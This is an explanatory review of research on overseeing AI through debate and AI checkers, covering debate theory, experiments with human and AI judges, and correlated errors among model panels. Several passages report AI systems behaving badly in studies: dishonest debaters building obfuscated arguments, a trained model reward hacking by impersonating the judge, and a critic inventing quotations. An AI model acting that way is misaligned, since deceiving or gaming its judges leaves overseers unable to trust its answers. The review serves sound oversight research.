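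Irving and colleagues show how far this narrowing can go with an example from mathematics. One model states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. The judge can test whether a single number is prime, but has no time to test a billion. If the model's total is wrong, its count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent says which. The model then splits that half in the same way, and after about 30 rounds a single number is left for the judge to test. A model that starts with a false total will lose, as long as the opponent can always tell which count is wrong.

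The general result comes from complexity theory and concerns a judge who can only do computations of *polynomial* length, in which the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. This judge can settle any question in a class called PSPACE by watching a perfectly played debate. Checking one model's answer without an opponent settles only the questions in NP, which researchers generally believe is a much smaller class. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues treat it only as an analogy for debates in front of people.

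For real debates to favor honest models, a lie must be harder to defend than to refute, each debater must expose the other's errors, and the judge must be able to follow the step that decides the dispute. Lies may be harder to defend because a false answer has to fit every fact the opponent might bring up, while the opponent needs only one fact that doesn't fit. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they leave the question of where this holds to experiments.

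### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The central claim fails when both debaters know that an argument is wrong but neither can find the mistake. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls this an *obfuscated argument* and reports that a dishonest debater could often construct one when people debated physics questions.

The very large number RSA-2048 illustrates how a dishonest debater can hide a false claim. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has any can pick a dividing point and claim that there are no factors below it and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the argument into smaller ranges, nearly every range the judge checks will contain no factors. In an argument with 1,000 steps,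 one of them false, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. The dishonest debater can also attack a long, sound argument by insisting that it has a mistake somewhere, and the judge will have trouble telling this false accusation from an honest debater's true one.

Barnes and Christiano think a debate could handle this example, but they built less obvious versions of it for all the physics questions they were studying. The debater picks a smaller claim that would probably be true if the false answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true anyway. After repeating this many times, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support the false answer.

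Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by making the opponent's job easier. One model, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true, without having to locate the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover's reward is larger the further off the estimate was, but only if it named the right direction.

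In a simplified version with one round, suppose that one of ten smaller claims is false and neither model can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a claim and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 10 points in the nine cases out of ten where the claim is true and loses 90 points in the one where it is false. On average it gains nothing, so a flaw that it can't locate gives it no advantage.

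But an honest prover can also lose if its argument is not *stable*. In a stable argument, if each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a small number. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favorable studies to change the majority, so ρ is 4, and a 1% chance of error in each study creates at most a 4% chance that the majority is wrong. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, and a 1% chance of error in each step could add up to a 100% chance that the conclusion is wrong. The procedure rejects such proofs even when they are sound, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the safer mistake.

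The guarantee is a theorem about idealized players and requires an honest prover that can correctly answer every smaller claim in its argument. The paper's July 2026 revision corrects an error in the definition of stability that had made the main theorem wrong.

### What the opponent and the judge have to do

Even when an error can be located, it hurts a dishonest debater only if the opponent notices it and points it out. The opponent has an incentive to do so, because it wins when the other side loses. Irving and colleagues suggest using two copies of the same model so that the debaters are equally capable. But both copies may believe the same falsehood, and then neither will challenge it. Training might also cycle between honesty and lying. Once both models have become honest, they may lose the ability to spot lies, and one of them can start lying again and win for a while. In other games,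 training against older versions of the opponent sometimes prevents such cycles.

The judge may also fail. People tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe, and a debate follows only one line of argument, which may rest on something that both models take for granted and the judge rejects. The argument may also involve concepts the judge doesn't know. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long that comes down to whether one statement follows from three others. A person can sometimes check that without understanding the terms, but might miss a hidden flaw. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, training them, and finding out which kinds of questions people can't judge. They also suggest letting a model argue that a question is too hard to settle, and rewarding it if the opponent can't show otherwise.

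### Facts and computations

The debate about primes ends with a number that the judge can test, but a debate about a fact usually ends with a source or an observation that the judge may not have access to. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin is never revealed.

"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) describes an experiment in which two programs argued about which digit a handwritten image showed, and a third program judged. The judge saw only six pixels, which the debaters took turns choosing. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about what a pixel looked like. The judge was right on 59.4% of images when it saw six random pixels and on 88.9% when the debaters chose them.

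A factual debate works the same way if the judge can open the article on berries. If both models argue from memory, one may say the article gives similar levels for raspberries and the other that it gives a quarter as much. The judge has to decide which model to believe, and further rounds only add more claims from memory. Even when the judge can open the article, the debaters can move on to whether its measurements were sound, which the judge couldn't check without a laboratory.

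The theory of debate treats the judge's answers as correct, so it doesn't solve the problem of a judge who makes mistakes. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One step in the review is deciding whether a study has clear methodological flaws, which requires human judgment. Debate can reduce the number of these judgments people have to make, but it can't ensure that the remaining ones are correct.

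Many facts that models learn are also hard to support with an argument. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge gained through step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by learning patterns in data. A model's high confidence in a fact may be justified because thousands of documents in its training data fit that fact, but the model can't show those documents to a judge. Barnes and Christiano suspect that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they could justify that confidence to a layperson step by step.

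### Early experiments and the hidden text

The first tests of debate on hard reading questions found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a long text argue for the right answer to a question and for a wrong one. Reading these arguments did not help people who had not read the full text. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counterarguments, and people still did about equally well with and without the arguments.

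*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) had more success with debates about science fiction stories that the judges could not read. The debaters were people, many from New York University's debate team. They could show the judge short passages from the story, which the software marked as genuine quotations. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of these debates. They did so 74% of the time in *consultancy*, where a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. When GPT-4 played the debaters and the consultant, debate and consultancy did equally well. In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

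*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that an AI judge became 4 percentage points more accurate when the debaters had been trained to win, while training consultants made no difference. But the judge was about as accurate, at around 77%, when two consultants argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. Either the debaters were not really refuting each other, or their refutations did not help the judge.

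Two 2024 studies, both summarized in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), suggest that debate helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges who could not see the text being debated. A Google DeepMind team found that when nothing was hidden from the judges, debate did not consistently beat having the judges answer directly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text, which suggests that debaters help partly by finding evidence. The experiment by Jain and colleagues fits this pattern, since selected quotes seemed to help reviewers while two opposing reports did not.

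### Debates about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on real factual claims about which people already had strong opinions. The study used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. The researchers recruited 68 judges from a pool of 650 candidates. Half of the judges had mainstream views on the disease and half had skeptical ones. Judges gave an initial verdict, took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, during which they could ask questions, and then gave a final verdict. GPT-4o could cite sources that the researchers had supplied, so it probably again had evidence that the judges knew only from its arguments. The results cover 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

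| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges scored 10 points higher overall with debate than with consultancy. Most of the difference came from judges with mainstream views. The consultant talked them out of right answers in 22.9% of sessions, while they switched from right to wrong in only 8.6% of debates. Among skeptics, debate's lead of 4.7 points was not statistically significant.

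The comparison makes debate look better than it would next to an ordinary chatbot, because the consultant had to defend a false verdict about half the time. Judges were right in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth, and in 37% when it argued for the falsehood. If judges reacted the same way to a consultant that chose its own side, a rough estimate is that it would have to be right about 70% of the time for judges to match their 70.1% accuracy with debate. With a more accurate consultant, judges would do better than with debate. Debate is therefore most useful when there is a real chance that the AI is misleading people or is often wrong.

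Debate also made judges less overconfident than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who always stated 50% confidence would score 0.25, slightly worse than the judges did after debates but much better than they did after consultancy.

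### Debates about unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues published a larger study in October 2026, with 507 people in five experiments. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, covering ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. One pair concerned US policy toward supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The team chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Each person picked the statement they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

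Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant gain. In consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is a viable path toward human oversight.

The final accuracy of 57.6% is a weaker result than the gain. Guessing would give 50%, and the percentages imply that about 92 people took part in this experiment, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 47% to 67% and includes chance. If the debate had merely confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen from 41.3% to about 50%, which is more than half of the measured gain. The consultancy group started at 51.3%, so it could not have gained anything this way. Comparing the final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, is therefore fairer, but with groups this small the 9-point gap could easily be due to chance.

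Other parts of the study are more encouraging. When the team combined several people's verdicts after a debate and gave confident people more weight, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement. Confident verdicts were also more often right. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of all verdicts after the debate were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with at least 75% confidence.

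The results were mixed when AI models read the debates as judges.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

GPT-5.2 improved and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, got worse, but no other AI judge changed by a statistically significant amount. Most of the models already knew the answers, so debate could do little to help them and could hurt them. When the researchers instructed the models to hold a false general belief, debate corrected some of them, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and pushed others, such as Claude Sonnet 4, further toward the false answer.

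The table also shows that, on these statements, debate made the people more accurate than they were alone, but still far less accurate than most of these models were without a debate. This gap doesn't count against using debate to supervise a model that can't be trusted, but it rules out complementarity here. The team wrote the statements and did not have experts in each field verify them, so some of the reference labels could be wrong.

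### When a critic helps an AI judge

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps. In their setup, one model proposes an answer and a critic decides whether to agree. The comparison is also fairer than one with ordinary consultancy, because the proposer never has to argue for an answer it rejects. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The table shows how much debate changed the judge's macro-F1, which weights both types of verdict equally, and how often the judge had checked the answer itself when its verdict was correct.

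| Debater and judge | Task | Change from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

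The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given simpler instructions. Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge kept doing its own checking. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize what the critic said instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the two conditions always occurred together, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

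Rebuttals made little difference. In the pairs where debate helped, judges who read only the opening statements gave the same verdict as those who read the full debate 94 to 99% of the time. The benefit came from a single independent critique, which costs less to run than a full debate. A judge can test an objection about code or a puzzle by working through it, but often needs a source to test one about a fact.

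### Training models by debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate for its original purpose, training a model. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved math problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. When the judge's approval was the only reward, the model soon learned *reward hacking*, scoring well without doing the task. Approval kept rising while accuracy fell, and by 60% of the way through training, nearly all of the model's solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic.

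The team then added a critic, played by the same model, and rewarded it more when the judge approved less of the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained with the right answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak. This stability matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall or when to stop training.

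The training did not make the critic honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely conceded. In early trials, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, so the team limited them to 150 words. When the team weakened the judge, the critic regularly invented quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply to the critic partly made up for the weaker judge. Rebuttals may therefore help during training, even though they did not help in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues.

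In a factual debate, software could expose invented quotations, as it did in the debates about stories, but it would miss genuine quotations taken out of context. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether debate training also works when answers can't be checked automatically. They expect judges to have more trouble telling plausible arguments from sound ones in those cases.

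## Errors that models share

A second model can catch a false claim only if it doesn't also accept the claim. If a chatbot writes that strawberries have four times as much vitamin C as raspberries, and the checker makes the same mistake, it will approve the sentence and nobody will look at it again. Debates and panels of AI judges have the same weakness. *False agreement* means that two judges accept the same false claim. How often this happens depends on how many false claims each judge accepts and on the judges' *error correlation*, the degree to which they are wrong on the same claims.

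Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express this as a formula. If one checker accepts a share *p*₁ of all false claims and another accepts a share *p*₂, the share that both accept is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ + *ρ* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)],

where *ρ* is the error correlation. The product *p*₁ × *p*₂ is the overlap that would occur by chance if the errors were independent, and the rest is the extra overlap from correlated errors. The table applies the formula to a checker that accepts 10% of false claims and a better one that accepts 5%.

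| Error correlation | False claims that both accept | Better checker's errors that the other one catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% | 0% |

At most 5% of false claims can get past both checkers, because the better checker accepts no more than that. At that limit, the weaker checker accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, so it adds nothing. A developer who knows only the two error rates can't tell whether 0.5% or 5% of false claims get past both checkers.

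A low correlation isn't enough either. Suppose the developer replaced the weaker checker with one that accepted 30% of false claims, but whose errors had a correlation of only 0.1 with the better checker's. False agreement would still be 2.5%.

### Checkers from different model families

One precaution is to use a checker from a different company than the chatbot. Gorbett and colleagues tested whether this helps, using 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets, which included simple facts, common misconceptions and statements about short texts. The team compared families using *probes* rather than the models' written answers. Probes are simple classifiers trained to tell true claims from false ones based on a model's internal activations.

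With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for mixed pairs, whose models came from different families. But false agreement was only slightly lower for mixed pairs, at 8.9% of false claims compared with 9.8%. With another type of probe, mixed pairs had a lower correlation (0.35 compared with 0.42) but slightly higher false agreement (8.9% compared with 8.4%). Two of the five families contained only one model each, so those two models could appear only in mixed pairs. They were less accurate than average, which made mixed pairs look worse. Without them, false agreement with the second type of probe was 8.4% for both kinds of pair.

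Mixing model families had little effect because the correlation accounted for only about half of the false agreement, and the rest came from the models' individual error rates. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer learns far more by testing a particular pair on labeled claims than by looking at who made the models.

These results may not carry over to checkers that write out their reasoning or search the web. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' own answers, they took only the probability of a "yes", without any reasoning. After they adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, false agreement was 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for the first type of probe. Almost all of this difference came from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers.

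### A check without reference labels

Measuring false agreement normally requires reference labels, which developers don't have for new claims. As a partial substitute, Gorbett and colleagues propose asking both models about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. For example, the claim might be that 61 is smaller than 72, and its opposite that 61 is larger. Because exactly one of these statements is true, if both models accept both, they have made a shared error, and developers can detect it without knowing which statement is true.

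Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true statement, so the check shows that the rate of false agreement is at least 6%, although it is actually 10%. The check misses the other 4 because both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, which is as consistent as a correct answer.

In the experiment, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the false agreements in the models' own answers, depending on the dataset, after the same adjustment for the tendency to say yes. A model that has learned to be consistent will rarely contradict itself even if it is often wrong, so passing the check is not evidence of accuracy. For example, two checkers that both overestimate the difference between strawberries and raspberries would accept the claim and reject its negation. The check also depends on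 well-formed opposites. "Strawberries contain vitamin C" and "Strawberries contain little vitamin C" can both be true, so a model that accepts both has not necessarily made an error.

Reviewers can find some of the remaining errors by checking claims on which the models agree. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that both probes had accepted and ranked them by the less certain probe's confidence. Of the least certain tenth, 23% were false, compared with 10% overall. A system that sends people only disputed claims would miss all of these errors.

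### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information a larger panel provides. The nine judges were models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used the majority choice of 100 crowd workers as the reference label.

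The number of *effective votes* is the number of independent judges who would provide as much information as the actual panel. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, it is

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*].

Nine judges count as nine votes if they are independent, but as only one if they always make the same mistakes. The average correlation (*ρ*) in this panel was 0.391, so its nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Adding judges with the same correlation brings the total closer to 1/*ρ*, so even a thousand would count as fewer than 2.6 votes.

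All nine judges agreed on 319 of the sentence pairs, and they were right on 90.9% of these. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right on more than 99.9%. Overall, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the panel did worse than its best member by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Using judges from different companies again offered little protection, since the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

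The judges interpreted sentences without searching for evidence, so this was not fact-checking. The labels came from a vote of crowd workers, at least 80% of whom agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs. All nine judges rejected the crowd's choice on 51 pairs, and the models may well have been right on some of these. Mistaken labels of this kind make judges' errors look more correlated than they are.

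Kohli's other results show that ambiguous sentences can't explain most of the correlation. The panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 clearer pairs, and it had 1.99 on RewardBench, a test with fixed reference labels in which judges choose the better of two answers. Neither test shows what happens when checkers look for evidence.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* is closer to the problem of factual claims. This 2026 benchmark tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

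### When a panel still works

A panel can be accurate even if it has few effective votes. In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), seven models at Amazon, each with three different prompts, checked product details against product descriptions, such as whether the text supported the claim that a laptop stand was silver. The 21 combinations of model and prompt had an average error correlation of 0.36, which is equivalent to about 2.6 effective votes. Yet their majority vote matched the final labels on 95.0% of 12,726 products, more than any single combination did. An expert audited 100 of the unanimous verdicts and found no errors.

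The 95.0% is somewhat inflated, because the team accepted most labels without expert review when the majority agreed with them. The audit is better evidence, although finding no errors in 100 verdicts is compatible with a true error rate of up to 3%. The judges probably did well because the answer was usually in the text they were given. Using different models also helped somewhat here. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

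Running one model many times gives even less independent information. Ding (*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 2026) analyzed runs in which GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, answered hard science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of the runs gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. The most common answer was wrong on 52% of all questions, so strong agreement barely indicated accuracy. Jain and colleagues had more success using agreement between runs as a measure of confidence, perhaps because their checker could find different evidence in each run.

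With three or more checkers, the error correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the checkers are wrong at once. Suppose three checkers judge four false claims, A to D, and each accepts two. If the first accepts A and B, the second A and C, and the third A and D, all three accept A. If the third accepts B and C instead, no claim is accepted by all three. In both cases, every pair of checkers shares exactly one error, and the error correlation of every pair is zero.

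Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found such a gap on a set of math problems. All 67 models were wrong on 5.2% of them, more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but no vote or router can pick a right answer that none of the models gave. Chen also asked graduate-level science questions without answer options, and all the models failed on the same 12.7%. With options, at least one of many models will often pick the right answer by luck. Judging a claim true or false leaves even more room for luck, so a panel's success at judging claims may be weak evidence that any of its members could correct them.

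### Whether better models share more errors

Two studies from 2025 suggest that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that two models had both answered incorrectly. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the average pair chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models shared more errors if they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. Accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies.

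In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. After adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, they found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They also found that AI judges favor models that resemble them. Judging from its own knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51%, against 41% for the small Qwen model).

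Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that even two unrelated models will both tend to fail on harder questions. Neither of the 2025 studies included difficulty in its main measure of how much agreement to expect. When Jo and colleagues added an estimate of each question's difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

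But the only way to estimate difficulty in these data is to see which questions the models get wrong. If all the models have the same blind spot, the method classifies those questions as hard and attributes the shared errors to difficulty. Jo and colleagues demonstrate this problem. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, the shared errors seemed to vanish, then reappeared as they added models from other companies. They conclude that the data can't show which explanation is right. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty doesn't explain the trend with capability, but they call that analysis preliminary.

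A false claim that gets past both models does the same harm to someone relying on the checker, whether the claim was hard to judge or both models had learned the same mistake. But the remedies differ, because a different model may avoid a learned mistake, while checking a claim that is hard for every model requires better evidence.

False agreement can also fall as checkers' errors become more correlated, because better models accept fewer false claims. Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, with an error correlation of 0.3, and their successors each accept 5%, with a correlation of 0.6. The share of false claims that both checkers accept falls from 8.8% to 3.1%. However, adding the second checker becomes less useful, because it catches only 38% of the first one's errors, down from 56%.

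### Where shared errors come from

A plausible cause is that developers train their models on much of the same text, including its mistakes. None of these studies varied the training data, so the evidence for this is indirect. Goel and colleagues found that the trend toward similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and that changing the architecture alone might not make models more diverse.

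The evidence is clearer when models work from the same material. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026), four models searched US companies' annual reports for loan conditions with a numerical limit, such as a maximum debt ratio. A program selected the passages, and all four models read them under the same instructions. Other AI models then read a sample of the reports in full. They found such a condition in 16 of 220 reports for which all four models had reported none. All 16 misses came from rules that the models shared, such as which passages the program selected or which types of clause the prompt asked for, and none from the models overlooking a clause they were supposed to report.

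Gun also changed one of the shared rules to count loan documents attached to a report as well as its main text. The share of reports with a limit rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points for every model, but the rate at which any two models disagreed changed by at most 0.3 points. Checking only for disagreements would therefore not have revealed that the original rule left something out. Because Gun relied on AI readers for the reference labels, the true number of shared misses could be higher.

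Fact-checkers can share material in the same way. If two checkers receive the same search snippet, and it ends before the figures for raspberries, both may approve the strawberry sentence even if they are very different models. Letting each checker run its own search helps only if the searches lead to different sources. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia text that exaggerated a director's awards. Two checkers that retrieved that text would both have accepted the false claim.

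### Pooling objections instead of counting votes

In the planted-error study by Nguyen and colleagues, six models together caught more errors than the best one alone. This does not contradict the weak results for voting, because the researchers counted an error as caught if any of the six had pointed it out. One model with an unusual strength was therefore enough, whereas in a majority vote the other five would have overruled it.

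Those models shared many errors too. Together, the six models missed 16.7% of the planted errors. Given how many each one missed, they would together have missed less than 1% if their misses had been independent. Pooling still works better than voting for finding errors because it misses a false claim only when every model misses it.

Pooling also collects false alarms. In another invented example, three checkers judge 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. Each checker catches 60% of the false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones, and their errors are independent.

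| Rule for rejecting a claim | False claims caught | True claims rejected | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker objects (no others used) | 60 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 57% |
| At least two of three object | 65 of 100 | 7 of 900 | 91% |
| Any of the three objects | 94 of 100 | 128 of 900 | 42% |

When checkers make errors independently, voting mainly removes false alarms and pooling mainly finds more errors in the claims. As the checkers' errors become more correlated, the results of both rules move toward those of a single checker. If the checkers all made exactly the same errors, all three rows would be the same.

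The number of false alarms that pooling adds depends on which systems a developer combines. *PRISM* (2026) tested several AI systems that review scientific papers. One found 64% of the known critical flaws, compared with 31% for human reviews. At least 3.6% of the flaws it reported were invented, compared with at least 16.2% for another system.

Someone therefore has to sort a pooled list, and a person can add information if their mistakes differ from the models'. Some evidence suggests that they do. Kohli estimates that ten crowd workers would have had about four to six effective votes on the sentence tasks, although this estimate favors the workers because the reference labels came from the same crowd. In the routing study by Xu and colleagues, the error correlation between people and the AI works out to about 0.28. That is well above zero but lower than the average correlation between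 the models in Kohli's panel, although the tasks were too different for a firm comparison.

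## Questions on which experts and answer keys are unreliable

The reference label for an advanced physics or biology question may depend on one specialist's judgment, and recent audits have found that such labels are often wrong.

### What makes a factual question hard

A better checker could settle some hard questions but not others, depending on where the difficulty comes from.

| Source of difficulty | Example | What a better checker could do |
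|---|---|---|
| Rare expertise | A calculation about black holes that only a few specialists know how to do | Settle the question |
| Time | A sentence in a research report that combines findings from many papers | Settle the question |
| Missing or private evidence | The vitamin C content of a box of strawberries that nobody has measured | Report that the evidence is missing |
| Dispute among experts | Whether ADHD medication raises the risk of heart disease | Describe the evidence and how strong it is |
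| Vague wording | Whether "most states" say that the UN Security Council lacks legitimacy | Point out what is vague |

Labels on disputed questions can also go out of date. SciFact, a public collection of scientific claims, labels as true the claim that ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) points out that a 2011 study supported this claim, but a 2024 study with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. A checker that finds the newer study and rejects the claim will be marked wrong.

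*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats the error in a label as the sum of three parts, which come from the item, the person labeling it and the occasion. A reviewer without medical knowledge may consistently reject the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. Another reviewer may accept one day that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then reject it the next day because they are tired. Asking more people helps with mistakes due to tiredness, and choosing people with medical knowledge helps with the vitamin D claim, but neither helps when the error comes from the item, as when a claim has two reasonable readings.

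### Specialists checking reports in their own fields

Huang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that AI can help people check hard claims. They recruited PhD students who had each published a peer-reviewed paper as first author in the area they would be checking. Each student proposed six research questions, AI research tools wrote a long report on each one, and the student chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The main test set contains 621 sentences from 15 reports in fields such as public health and control theory, so at three reports per person it draws on only five specialists.

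The researchers hid 143 test claims with known answers among these sentences. They made 120 false claims by altering real sentences from the reports to imitate errors they had seen AI tools make, such as citing the wrong source, reversing cause and effect, or dropping a qualification. The other 23 were true, narrow claims with a citation, and an AI model and then a person confirmed that the cited source supported them. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. When the specialists later saw the test claims and how the researchers had made them, they agreed with 99.3% of the labels.

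The specialists first judged all the claims without AI verdicts. In three further rounds, an AI agent also judged the claims, and where it disagreed with the current verdict, it submitted its own verdict with reasons and evidence. The specialists then audited the objections and accepted one only if its case was stronger. They did not know how good each agent was.

| Round | Source of the objections | Test claims judged correctly | Claims that needed a specialist's attention |
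|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 87 of 143 (60.8%) | 621 |
| 1 | A general-purpose agent using GPT-4.1 | 115 of 143 (80.4%) | 361 |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval, the team's own checker, using GPT-4.1 | 122 of 143 (85.3%) | 247 |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval using GPT-5 | 130 of 143 (90.9%) | 182 |

The later rounds were also cheaper. The initial review took 65.5% of the specialists' time, and the three audits together took the rest.

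Specialists rejected most of the AI's mistaken objections. The paper breaks down how verdicts changed during an audit, and its totals match round 1.

| Before the audit | Test claims | Specialist right after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist and AI both right | 64 | 64 |
| Specialist wrong, AI right | 40 | 32 |
| Specialist right, AI wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Specialist and AI both wrong | 16 | 0 |

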